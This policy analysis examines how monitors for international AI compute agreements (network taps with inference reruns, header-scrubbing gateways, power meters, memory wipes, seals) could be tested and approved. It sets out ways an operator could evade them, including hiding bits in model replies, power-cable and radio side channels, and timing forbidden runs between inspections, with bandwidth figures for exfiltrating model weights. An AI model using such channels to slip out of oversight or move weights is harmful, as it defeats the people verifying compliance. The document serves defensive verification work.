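2. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets, without knowing where one message ends and the next begins. It sends only the hashes, and both sides store them.
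3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch contains.
4. Some time later, the inspectorate picks hashes at random. The operator loads the matching traffic into an isolated cluster at its own site.
5. The cluster has at least three separate computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectorate trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model on the customer's question and checks whether the work was allowed.
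6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the cluster.

The rerun has to reproduce the original reply exactly. This is difficult because AI chips round their results at every step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Occasionally this changes a word in the reply. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model and software, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding in software for a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but he describes the program as a proof of concept, not optimised for speed.

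The inspectorate can do the rerun on fast commercial chips without trusting them. The inspectorate's own simple computer sends the chips the question but not the reply that the operator claims, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that reply to fake a match. The simple computer then compares the chips' reply with the claimed one.

A rerun can go wrong in three ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

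| What goes wrong | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The traffic is missing or does not match its hash | The operator has failed the check outright |
| The rerun produces a different reply | The operator's description was false, the work was not what it claimed, or there was a technical fault |
| The computers disagree with each other | At least one is faulty or compromised, so no verdict leaves and an investigation starts |

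The inspectorate's computer could also cause a disagreement on purpose. Each deliberate fault could pass one bit of secret information to the inspectorate, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults to accept.

A laboratory can test this by mixing false records with honest ones and counting how many the reruns catch. If the reruns would catch every false record, 3,000 random checks without a mismatch show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre, but 0.1% of the work of 200,000 chips equals the work of 200 chips running all the time.

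False mismatches, where an honest operator's workload fails the check, matter just as much. The draft expects automated checks of millions of workloads a day, so even one false mismatch per million would trigger an investigation every day or so. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million honest reruns with no mismatch. A computer can do that many reruns, though nobody could test seals that many times.

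Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated cluster. They let the operator prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain reply, without revealing the data. The proofs are slow, but this matters less if only a random sample of replies is checked. A system cited in the draft took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 3,000 such proofs would take 28 days on one chip, or a day on 28 chips. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't automatically reproduce the rounding on AI chips. Reproducing that rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

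### A gateway with no shared processor

A matching rerun shows that the declared request explains the traffic, but the operator might still hide a second message in it, for example in the timing of the packets or in their headers (the labels that route them). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that removes such messages and also computes the hashes.

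The gateway sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could choose freely, then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Some header values have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could use them to hide a message. So each side's device commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

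No processor in the gateway has to be trusted by both sides. The inspectorate's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator's device then adjusts the timing of the hashes, in case the timing contains a hidden signal. A second splitter lets the inspectorate check that the operator's device did not change the hashes themselves.

This makes the laboratory's job manageable, because testers don't have to prove that a processor contains no hidden function, which is nearly impossible. They can make each side's device misbehave on purpose, by dropping a hash, altering one or adding extra data, and measure how often the other side notices. They also need to test what happens after the two processors disagree, because the MIRI draft leaves open how an alarm could then reach the inspectorate safely.

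Speed also needs testing. The Oxford team's simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, over 2,500 times as many. Other researchers have built devices that clean headers at that speed, but they assumed the devices would have a single trusted owner. Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs to be tested in practice, and they want specialists in cyber and physical security to attack it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with one AI server, one gateway and one server for the reruns.

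#### Messages hidden in the model's replies

The largest remaining leak is in the replies themselves. If the reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences, the operator can exploit that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to send out a model of one terabyte in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the operator controls all the replies. The other leaks that the team put a figure on are far smaller. By faking hardware failures at the normal rate, for example, the operator could send only about a thousand bits a day.

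Exact reruns would close most of this gap because they leave no tolerance to exploit. A laboratory could check this by giving testers a block of random data and measuring how much they can smuggle out in replies that still pass the rerun. It should run this test early, since there is little point in perfecting the gateway if the replies leak thousands of times more than everything else.

### What both designs need from the building

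Neither design works if the operator can send data around the taps, so both depend on somebody controlling the building.

| | Cankaya and colleagues | *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the site | Physical monitoring must ensure that all traffic passes through the gateway, but the design does not cover how | Continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, with sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound |
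| Installation | A tap on every wire that carries information in or out | Checks that people have wired and installed the devices correctly. How to install the taps securely and supply them with power remains open |
| Parts that both sides inspect | Splitters and one-way optical parts | The same, plus enclosures, with inspections at random |
| The place where reruns happen | A separate facility that the design leaves to others | A small isolated cluster with stricter protection than the rest of the site, because even a few leaked bits could matter |

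A laboratory can test a tap on a bench, but meeting these requirements also depends on the particular building and the people who work in it. If installers miss a single cable, traffic can bypass even a perfect tap. In a realistic trial, testers would therefore secretly add a few extra connections to a working data centre before an installation team fitted the taps. They would then report how many of these connections the installers and inspectors found. The trial should also include power cuts, which an operator could cause on purpose.

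### How much leakage is acceptable?

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines ways around the taps, including radio signals, hidden optical fibres, sound, and electrical signals in power cables and cooling water. Some can carry a lot of data. In one experiment the paper cites, radio emissions from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.

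MIRI would tolerate leaks of single-digit kilobits per second, which allows much cheaper defences than stopping every leak would require. At five kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

The calculation rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data that a noisy channel can carry:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The inspectorate can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise with jammers that the operator cannot predict. The operator would also have to transmit faintly to avoid being noticed by the inspectorate's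 sensors.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks worth about $32 million, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. This estimate and the judgement that the defences would work both come from a three-week study. The estimate assumes mass production, but manufacturers now make the most expensive parts, the power filters, mostly by hand and to order. It also excludes the cost of guards and inspections.

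Those exclusions could easily cost more than the parts. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 174 groups of this size, so the parts would cost between $6 million and $26 million. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices would put about $40 million of hardware at risk. Even if inspectors found nothing in ten randomly chosen racks, up to 26% of all the racks could still have been altered, according to the formula used for seals.

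#### What could get out at five kilobits per second

The figure of three and a half years assumes a single leak. But MIRI would draw a boundary around each group of racks, or even each rack, and each group could leak at the tolerated rate. If all 174 groups sent out different parts of the same model at once, the whole model would get out in about a week. The operator would have to hide 174 transmitters, which would greatly increase the risk of getting caught. Even so, an agreement should limit leakage from the whole data centre as well as from each group.

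Text is a bigger problem because it takes up far less space than a model. At five kilobits per second, an operator could send out 54 megabytes a day, or about 18,000 pages of plain text, which could hold the results of a great deal of secret research or planning. The MIRI system overview regards secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and a five-kilobit limit would do little to stop the results from getting out. MIRI calls a few kilobits per second "borderline useless" for secretly spreading inference across machines, especially if the inspectorate also wipes their memory regularly. That may be true when one model's work is spread across many racks, but one group of racks can run a model by itself and needs to send out only the answers.

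The Oxford and MIRI estimates also have to fit together. Spread over roughly 350 groups of racks, the 40 million bits per second hidden in replies comes to about 115 kilobits per second for each group, more than 20 times MIRI's limit. (Cankaya is the lead author of the Oxford paper and wrote both MIRI documents, so their agreement on other points isn't independent confirmation.)

#### Checking the estimates

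MIRI expects that parties to an agreement will want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design. A laboratory could start with one enclosure around a few racks and measure:

- how much the finished enclosure weakens radio signals and sound, with all its cables, pipes and air ducts in place, and again after technicians have opened the doors many times
- how much data can pass through the power cables and cooling water
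- how often sensors and inspectors find transmitters that testers have hidden, and how often they raise a false alarm over normal equipment
- whether the jamming disturbs the servers, and how much electricity the filters waste
- what manufacturers would charge for filters in large numbers, and how many guards and inspectors a site needs

The power cables are the first thing to test, because filters built to protect government secrets usually let through signals in the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that these signals could carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second on each cable. A group of eight racks has 64 cables, so the total could be between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second, at least 60 times the tolerated leak. MIRI proposes adding unpredictable noise to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the cables would together leak 3,200 bits per second,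 which is still much of the tolerated amount. The demonstration MIRI cites used ordinary radios, so a laboratory would have to show that the technique also works on high-power cables.

Testers who send two kilobits per second out of the enclosure have shown that at least that much can escape, but a better team might send more. To get an upper limit, the laboratory has to measure the strongest signal the operator could send unnoticed and the noise in the channel, then apply the theorem. That limit covers only the channels on MIRI's list. MIRI claims that the list covers every important channel, but it admits that this is a strong claim and asks for criticism, so testers should spend some of their time looking for channels that are missing from it.

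### Bandwidth limits, power meters and memory wipes

An inspectorate could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Large training runs need very fast links between groups, while a group running inference for customers needs only a few gigabits per second to the outside. A low limit would therefore allow inference but slow training across groups.

The slowdown depends on how often the groups have to exchange results. Sending one complete update for a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, over a link of five gigabits per second takes 112 seconds. This would cripple training if the groups had to exchange updates every few seconds. Hourly exchanges would take up only about 3% of the time, although less frequent exchanges make training less efficient. MIRI itself warns that an operator could train with much less bandwidth than usual at moderate cost. A laboratory should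 have skilled engineers train a model under the proposed limit and report how much extra computing they need. If they need only 20% more, the limit hardly matters. Reruns of the tapped traffic would be a better safeguard, since the operator would have to explain what the updates were.

Computing work that sends no data out still uses electricity. An inspectorate could compare the power a server draws with the power its declared jobs should need. Any surplus might come from undeclared work.

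Testers would first compare the power meter with a trusted one. Next they would check how well power use predicts computing for many kinds of job, including jobs designed to look like something else. They would also try to change the reading on its way from the cable to the inspectorate. If the reading comes from the server's own electronics, the operator may be able to alter it. A separate meter on the supply cable is therefore a useful check, though it also counts the power used by fans and pumps.

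In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% measurement error could hide computing equivalent to that of 10,000 chips. Independent errors on individual servers would largely cancel out over thousands of servers, but an operator could push the errors in the same direction by choosing jobs that do more computing per watt than the benchmark. The laboratory should therefore report both the average error and the largest error that testers can cause on purpose.

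An AI model can help interpret the readings. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used power, temperature and other data to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of the model being trained or run. The draft leaves open whether this method would still be reliable if an operator tried to mislead the AI model.

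Memory wipes limit how long secret work can build up. The inspectorate fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the random data leaves no room for anything else, the old contents must be gone. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, which ran its first experiments on Nvidia's H200 chips, estimates that this would take about 24 hours on a newer GB200 system, mostly because its disks are slow. A full wipe every month would take up about 3% of the operator's computing time. Leaving out the disks would cut the wipe to about 43 minutes, but the operator could save its secret work on them. Testers should also hide an undeclared drive in a server and see whether the server still passes.

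### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing plans to have outsiders attack a complete monitoring system on working servers. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at an unnamed government-funded research institute. The first version uses 16 Nvidia H100 chips in two servers that also do the institute's normal work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post on behalf of both companies, says the testbed is already operating.

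Lucid wants to verify three claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | An identity anchored in each server's hardware, with a separate audit of its physical location |
| How the operator uses it | A signed list of jobs, compared with power readings and other measurements |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from secure enclaves |

One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, measured against H100 benchmarks. The others are to detect unauthorised movement of the chips, to detect network traffic above approved limits, and to fix every High or Critical vulnerability the testers find.

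Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute makes the technical decisions about the attacks. The institute also writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The attacks include substituted firmware, false attestation, false power readings, hidden network routes, side channels and physical tampering. The parties agree on a publication rule before testing begins, and the results are published even if they are bad.

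This is the company's own account, and it sets out a plan and targets rather than results. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, that the system can't monitor undeclared chips, and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

The targets are weaker than the plan for the attacks. "Detection" could mean catching one unauthorised move or 59 in a row, and only the second would establish a detection rate of 95%. No target covers false alarms or the effort that a successful attack should require. The 10% target applies to benchmarks, which are not designed to deceive the meter. Finding fewer serious vulnerabilities would make it easier to keep the promise to fix them all.

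#### Is the host institute independent?

The institute runs the cluster and also directs the attacks on its monitoring equipment. This is ideal in one respect, because an inspected operator would also have custody of the servers and know the building. Lucid also can't prepare for the attacks because it doesn't know about them, whereas product certification never solved the problem of advance preparation.

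But the institute has agreed to host the project and has users who need the servers. It may avoid attacks that could interrupt their work, damage expensive chips or expose weaknesses in its own security, none of which would deter a hostile operator. Lucid still controls part of the scope, because it decides which claims to test and which equipment to install. The arrangement therefore falls short of the test in the second section, because the institute could keep a serious flaw hidden by not testing for it.

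A few inexpensive changes would help. The institute could give a third party a sealed copy of its test plan before starting, so that readers of the final report could see which attacks the institute dropped. A second team with no connection to the site could choose some of the attacks. The publication rule should also specify who publishes the report and when, so that Lucid can't keep postponing it.

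### How far the field has got

Amodo keeps a status report on the technology for checking AI workloads by recomputation. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo judges that the basic algorithms have made significant progress. Amodo grades four other areas as not on track: the security of the servers that do the reruns, the reporting of results, assurance that people have installed taps correctly, and physical security and audits. Adversarial testing of recomputation had not started.

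Lucid has a reason to quote these grades, since they make its testbed look necessary. Amodo also has a stake in the field, since it is building a pilot system with taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by Amodo's head, tomsmilton, urges the British government to start by collaborating on existing projects. But a company promoting its own field has little to gain from inventing failures, and the poor grades match what the designers list as unfinished.

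Lucid's first version will do little to fill the gap in testing recomputation. It records measurements of the network traffic but doesn't keep the full copy needed to rerun the work. Lucid intends to develop recomputation quickly and have testers attack it in its partners' clusters. Amodo's pilot already combines taps with reruns, so it may be the better first system to test, provided someone other than Amodo chooses the attacks.

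## What results should a device show before an inspectorate relies on it?

AI monitors do not yet have to meet any fixed standard before use, partly because no inspectorate uses them. The IAEA has had to set a standard for its own equipment, and a positive vulnerability assessment is only one of many requirements, as Brockman and colleagues explain.

### How the IAEA authorizes equipment

The IAEA first defines what its inspectors need. Member states help develop the equipment through support programmes that the agency coordinates, and the agency then tests it. The agency evaluates whether the equipment meets its specifications, how reliable and portable it is and, most importantly, whether inspectors can use it in nuclear facilities. Equipment that works for long periods without an inspector present must also be highly reliable and authenticate the source of its data. The agency then authorizes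 both equipment and software for routine inspections through a quality assurance procedure.

Unattended systems and equipment shared with an operator also undergo the extra tests described in the fifth section. Any device can fail because inspectors find it too awkward to use, even if it resists every attack. This is reasonable for security too, because people who struggle with a device tend to skip steps, which an operator can exploit.

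The meaning of a "positive" assessment is less obvious, since Johnston, one of Brockman's co-authors, held that no device passes an assessment. A positive result would then have to mean that the attacks testers found are too expensive, or too likely to leave traces, to be worthwhile for an operator. The inspectorate should set the threshold for that judgment before it sees the results.

### Why the first assessment should come early

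Brockman and colleagues recommend early assessment because a flaw found late can waste years of work. For example, if a design has a 40% chance of a serious flaw, and finding it at the end would waste $8 million of work, the expected waste is $3.2 million. If an early assessment costs $500,000 and finds 70% of such flaws when each can still be repaired for $200,000, the chance of a late failure would fall to 12%, and the expected total cost of assessment, repairs and waste would be about $1.5 million.

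With these figures, the early assessment is worth paying for if it finds more than about 16% of serious flaws. It would be a poor investment if the device is cheap to redesign, or if most of the flaws come from manufacturing and installation, since drawings don't show those.

Some weaknesses are also practically impossible to fix after a device is built. In the IAEA's older cameras, data crossed a stretch of cable unsigned, and fixing this took a new generation of cameras. An assessor who had raised the problem at the design stage would have saved a lot of trouble.

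### Replacing the metal cap seal

One of the IAEA's main seals, which dates from the 1960s, is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that snaps shut over a loop of wire. Staff scratch and solder a unique pattern inside each cap and photograph it. Months or years later, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the pattern with the photograph.

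Heidi Smartt, a Sandia researcher quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, says the materials cost perhaps a dollar, but examining the returned seals takes about two staff members. She calls the examination "relatively subjective" because staff look at and feel each seal for anything that worries them. The agency verified over 17,000 seals in 2021, so small differences in judgement could affect many results.

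The IAEA wanted a replacement that showed tampering more clearly, had better unique markings and could be checked by inspectors on site. After building and testing prototypes, it adopted the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched on its surface. Inspectors take three reference photographs with a special reader when they attach the seal, and compare them with new photographs at a later visit. The agency piloted the seal before a wider rollout. Nuclear Engineering International does not mention a vulnerability assessment of the new seal, although the agency's own rule would have required a favourable one.

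The new seal should give faster and more consistent results, but inspectors now also depend on the reader, its software and the stored photographs, and they may trust the reader too much. The agency would have learned little about these risks from testing the metal cap, so a new way of inspecting needs its own blind test even when the new seal does the same job as the old one.

The changeover also creates a risk, because while both types of seal are in use, an operator can look for a container that still has the weaker type. An inspectorate should therefore put the better seals on the most sensitive containers first.

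Sandia researchers used the IAEA's published requirements to develop a different seal, though the agency is not their customer. Damage lets in air, which irreversibly turns the material brown. The stain can start to appear within an hour and is very easy to see after 24 hours. That speed suits an inspectorate that visits every few months but would be less suitable for one that checks a container several times a day, so approval should specify the use.

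### A sequence of gates

A gate is a test result that a device must achieve before an inspectorate may rely on it for a stated use. The seven gates below combine precedents from seals, cameras, warhead monitors and certified products. No inspectorate has published this sequence as a rule. The last column separates established practice from proposals.

| Gate | Evidence required | What failure should trigger | How established it is |
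|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | A written description of the use, of everything the operator can reach and of every part that each side has to trust, which outside assessors have searched for weaknesses | Redesign before anyone builds a prototype | The IAEA has done this for at least one seal, the VOID-3 adhesive label |
| Attack on a prototype | A report from a team with no part in the design, giving the time, skill, money and access that each successful attack took | Redesign if an attack is cheap and works on every unit, otherwise repair | Established at the IAEA, which requires a positive assessment. Planting flaws to measure the team's skill is a proposal |
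| Repair and retest | The old attacks no longer work, and a new search finds no cheaper ones | Another round of repairs, or an end to the project if each repair opens a new weakness | Testers have long recommended it, but users rarely pay for it |
| Blind test | A detection rate for each attack and a false-alarm rate, both from ordinary inspectors | Better inspection procedures or training, then changes to the device | Occasional, even at Los Alamos |
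| Trial at a working site | Several months of fault records, the results of staged attacks, and the operator's host certification | Repairs to the installation and another trial | Field trials are established. Staging attacks during them is mostly a proposal |
| Approval for one stated use | All the earlier results, compared with a threshold that the parties set beforehand | A narrower use, or use only alongside other devices | Partly established. The IAEA repeats its analysis when it shares equipment with an operator |
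| Reassessment | A new attack with current tools, and an examination of units taken out of service | Provisional status with a deadline, then withdrawal | Mostly a proposal |

The device should pass the cheapest tests first. An operator also learns more about the device at each stage and has the hardware in its own building by the site trial, so it is better to find a fundamental weakness before then.

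The early attack can be short and still be useful. The Los Alamos team often thought of a successful attack on a seal within minutes, so a team that spends a week attacking a prototype should eliminate the weakest designs and have more time for the few that remain.

If inspectors do badly in the blind test, the inspectorate should check their procedure before blaming the device, since changing the procedure was often the simplest way to address weaknesses in seals. A new procedure needs another blind test, preferably with inspectors who haven't seen the attacked units.

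An approval should specify the violation the device is meant to reveal, the type of site, the hardware and firmware version, the inspection procedure and the longest allowed gap between visits. For example, an inspectorate might approve a location check for generating leads about smuggled chips, but not as proof that a rival state is keeping a treaty. A maker advertising the approval would have to state the approved use as well.

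#### When should an approval expire?

When codebreaking overtook the security of European tachographs, an approval with an expiry date would at least have forced someone to look.

The laboratory's results can help to set the date. Suppose testers need 24 weeks to defeat a monitor, and the inspectorate will not accept a device that anyone could defeat in less than eight. If better tools, including AI models, halve the time every year, it will fall to eight weeks after

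log₂(24 / 8) ≈ 1.6 years

so the approval should last no longer than about 19 months. Nobody has measured that rate of improvement for monitoring hardware, and it could be slower or much faster. Testers could estimate it by repeating one old attack each year with the newest tools, which would cost far less than a full assessment.

Some events should trigger reassessment before the scheduled date, including a firmware update, a change of supplier for a critical part, a published attack on a similar product, or an unexplained change in the fault rate. A minor firmware update might need only a few days of work on the changed code, since an inspectorate could not keep up if it had to repeat every gate four times a year.

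### How good is good enough?

An inspectorate can base its threshold on what cheating is worth to the operator. Rearranging the deterrence condition from the third section gives the chance of detection, *D*, that it needs:

*D* > (*G* − *K*) / *C*

As before, *G* is the gain from cheating, *K* the cost of the attack and *C* the cost of getting caught. The condition assumes that the operator keeps the gain even if inspectors discover the cheating afterwards. If they discover it before the operator has finished, the operator loses the gain as well, and the threshold is lower:

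*D* > (*G* − *K*) / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $300 million to an operator, getting caught would cost it $400 million, and attacking the monitor costs almost nothing. To make cheating unprofitable, the inspectorate needs a detection rate above 75% if it finds out after the operator has gained from the run, but only above about 43% if it finds out in time to prevent that gain.

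The time needed to cheat determines which of these applies. If the run takes 100 days and inspectors examine the monitor every 30 days, they will make at least three visits during it. If the visits are independent, a 17% chance of detection at each one gives 43% overall. But an operator who has practised the attack and fools the inspectors once will probably fool them on all three visits, and in that case each visit needs the full 43% chance.

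A run that takes only 20 days is harder to catch in time. If such runs start at random times, a third will begin and end between visits. An operator who knows the schedule can fit every run between visits, so the inspectorate can only detect it afterwards, when the 75% threshold applies. Unannounced visits at random times would prevent operators from timing runs this way, without changing the hardware.

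If the gain rises to $500 million, the threshold for late detection is 125%, which no device can reach, however thoroughly a laboratory tests it. The parties then have to increase the penalty or ensure they catch violations early, when the threshold is 56%. This problem could easily arise with AI, where a state may believe that a short secret lead is worth more than any penalty another state could impose.

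Both the gain and the penalty are political guesses, so the inspectorate should use the highest plausible gain and the lowest plausible penalty. A 75% detection rate would be just enough to deter the operator in the example, but a clean reading would multiply the odds that the operator is honest by only four. If the operator might cheat anyway, the inspectorate needs a much higher rate.

These thresholds also affect how many units the blind test needs. By the formula for seals, detecting all of 11 attacked units is enough to show a detection rate above 75% for one method of attack, while showing a rate above 95% takes 59 units. A laboratory shouldn't spend its whole budget proving 95% for one attack if 75% is enough and there are four other attacks to test.

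#### The price of false alarms

Most monitors can catch more violations if their users accept more false alarms. Suppose a power meter has two settings, the inspectorate makes 1,000 checks a year on honest operators, and each investigation costs $200,000:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations detected | False alarms a year | Cost of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive setting | 75% | 1 | $200,000 |
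| More sensitive setting | 90% | 20 | $4 million |
| More sensitive setting, with a second check before any investigation | 81% | 1 | $200,000, plus the second checks |

The last row assumes that the second check confirms 90% of real violations and only 5% of false alarms, independently of the first. Adding this check is the best choice if the threshold is 75%, because the less sensitive setting leaves no margin. But if the second check takes a month, the violation may be over by then.

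If twenty investigations a year found nothing, the operator would have a good argument for ignoring the twenty-first, which is probably a bigger problem than the money the investigations cost. An inspectorate should therefore set a maximum false-alarm rate as well as a minimum detection rate, and require a device to meet both.

### Layers and what they share

No single device has to reach the threshold if several watch for the same violation. Suppose an inspectorate uses a network tap, a power meter and a camera, and each misses 20% of violations. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is

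0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator has found one weakness that defeats all three devices. The chance of a miss becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

which is about seven times as high. Adding a fourth device of the same quality would reduce this only to about 5.2%, because it does nothing about the shared weakness. Halving the chance of a shared weakness would reduce it to about 3.3%. Money for another sensor would usually be better spent on having testers attack the existing ones together.

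The shared weakness matters even more if the operator cheats repeatedly. When misses are independent, an operator has almost no chance of getting away with ten violations in a row. But a weakness that defeats all three devices once will probably defeat them again, so the chance that all ten go unnoticed is still about 5%.

Shared weaknesses often lie outside the sensors. Besides a power supply or a clock, the devices might share a software library or the same type of casing seal. The same contractor may have installed them, or one reviewer may check all their results. At the design review, assessors should list everything that two or more devices depend on, and the team that attacks the prototypes should start with that list.

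The 5% in the example is an illustration, and no laboratory could measure such a figure accurately. If a team searches for a shared weakness and finds none, one is less likely to exist, but how much less depends on the team's skill. An inspectorate would be wise to repeat its calculation with 1%, 5% and 20%. If the system meets its threshold only at 1%, its safety margin depends on an unchecked assumption.

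The 0.8% also applies only if the inspectorate acts on any single alarm. If each device gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, at least one of the three will do so in about 3% of checks. Requiring two devices to agree reduces false alarms to about 0.03%, but raises the chance of missing a violation from 0.8% to 10.4%, even if the devices share no weakness. Whoever approves a layered system therefore has to assess the rule for combining the alarms as well as the devices.

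### What if an agreement cannot wait?

Passing all the gates could take 17 months if the attack on the prototype takes six, repairs and retesting another six, the blind test two and the site trial three. Two governments that had just agreed to limit AI training might want monitoring within weeks. Even an untested monitor would catch at least some careless violations that would be missed without one. Strict gates also give opponents of the agreement a respectable way to block it, by asking for more tests.

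This objection is right that an imperfect device has value, but only if nobody relies on it too much. An untested monitor does harm when it replaces inspectors or leads a government to allow activity it would otherwise have forbidden. Provisional use can avoid this harm if it meets three conditions.

The inspectorate should plan as though the device might detect nothing, and keep enough visits or resident inspectors to meet the threshold without it. This is expensive and intrusive, and some hosts will refuse. If they do, the agreement has to depend more on limiting the activity.

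Those limits keep the gain from cheating small. The formula for late detection can also show how small the gain must be. If the inspectorate is confident of only a 30% detection rate and getting caught costs the operator $400 million, the operator is deterred only from violations worth less than $120 million. The agreement could cap the number of chips at a site, or how long they run between visits, so that a secret training run would be worth less than $120 million. As the device passes more gates, the parties can raise the cap.

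The approval also needs an expiry date, because provisional arrangements tend to become permanent. If the monitoring stops when the approval expires, an operator who dislikes it has a reason to delay the tests. If the operator has to shut down instead, a rival could delay the tests to hurt it. A better default would burden both sides, for example by lowering the operator's cap and making the inspectorate pay for a larger team of inspectors.

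Even a device that is needed urgently should pass a short design review and a week or two of attempts to defeat it, and the operator needs to check that it is safe and does not spy. Provisional use has one advantage over laboratory testing, since months on real sites show how often the device gives false alarms. But it also gives the operator a unit to study, and if the final version is nearly identical, the operator will have had months to look for ways to defeat it before it is approved.

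### The US Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring monitoring hardware, or something similar, before requiring anyone to test whether an operator could defeat it. The Chip Security Act would make exporters protect advanced AI chips against illegal diversion to countries such as China. The Commerce Department would be the inspectorate, and the foreign buyer would be the operator.

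The bill has moved quickly since the autumn. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the measure had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text.

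*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), set out on 28 June as a proposed addition to the House defence bill, does not require adversarial testing before a device or procedure counts as a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism can be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a periodic statement from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, or a ping-based location check. The Secretary of Commerce may also accept anything else that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone astray. The amendment sets no detection rate and does not specify who should try to defeat the mechanism.

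The timetable puts the question of tampering after the requirement to use the mechanisms:

| Deadline | What the June text requires |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | A report to Congress on the mechanisms that the Secretary plans to propose |
| 270 days | Draft regulations |
| One year | A final rule, and a mechanism for every covered chip that goes abroad |
| Two years, then once a year for three years | An assessment of possible improvements, which covers their susceptibility to tampering |
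| Up to two years after an assessment | The Secretary may require improved mechanisms |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, exporters could have to use the mechanisms a year before the government had to report on tampering. The later assessment would usefully recur for several years and have to estimate the cost of large-scale tampering, which is close to the *K* in the deterrence formula. But the Secretary could complete it from documents and interviews. It also concerns methods of preventing tampering and misuse, and the text is unclear about whether these include the location checks and audits already in force.

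Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary must give Congress 30 days' notice and a "detailed quantitative analysis" before waiving the requirement on grounds of competitiveness and national security. The Secretary can accept a mechanism without a comparable analysis of how hard it is to defeat.

The June text does require the Secretary to consult hardware security experts, and the first report must recommend mechanisms that would detect smuggling effectively. The experts might well recommend attack tests. But consultation produces opinions about a mechanism, and the seal results show that products that look secure often aren't.

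#### Two opposite complaints

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the bill is too slow. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, compared the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 with one from May 2025. The deadline for requiring mechanisms had moved from 180 days to a year, and improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, so the audits should be random or at very short notice. Such audits, like the random visits in the threshold example, would cost little and need no new technology.

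The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the bill. Eastland reported that Nvidia belonged to an industry group that made a similar complaint. Nvidia has since decided to make its own tracking software compulsory for cloud customers abroad, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible but doesn't show that the mechanisms have been tested.

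Provisional approval would partly meet both complaints. Commerce could require a simple mechanism soon, as Rehman wants, and let the approval lapse unless an independent team had attacked the mechanism by a fixed date. Until then, Commerce could run surprise audits on a random sample of the chips that appear to be in the right place. The June text seems to allow this, since it lets the Secretary combine mechanisms and vary them by region and buyer.

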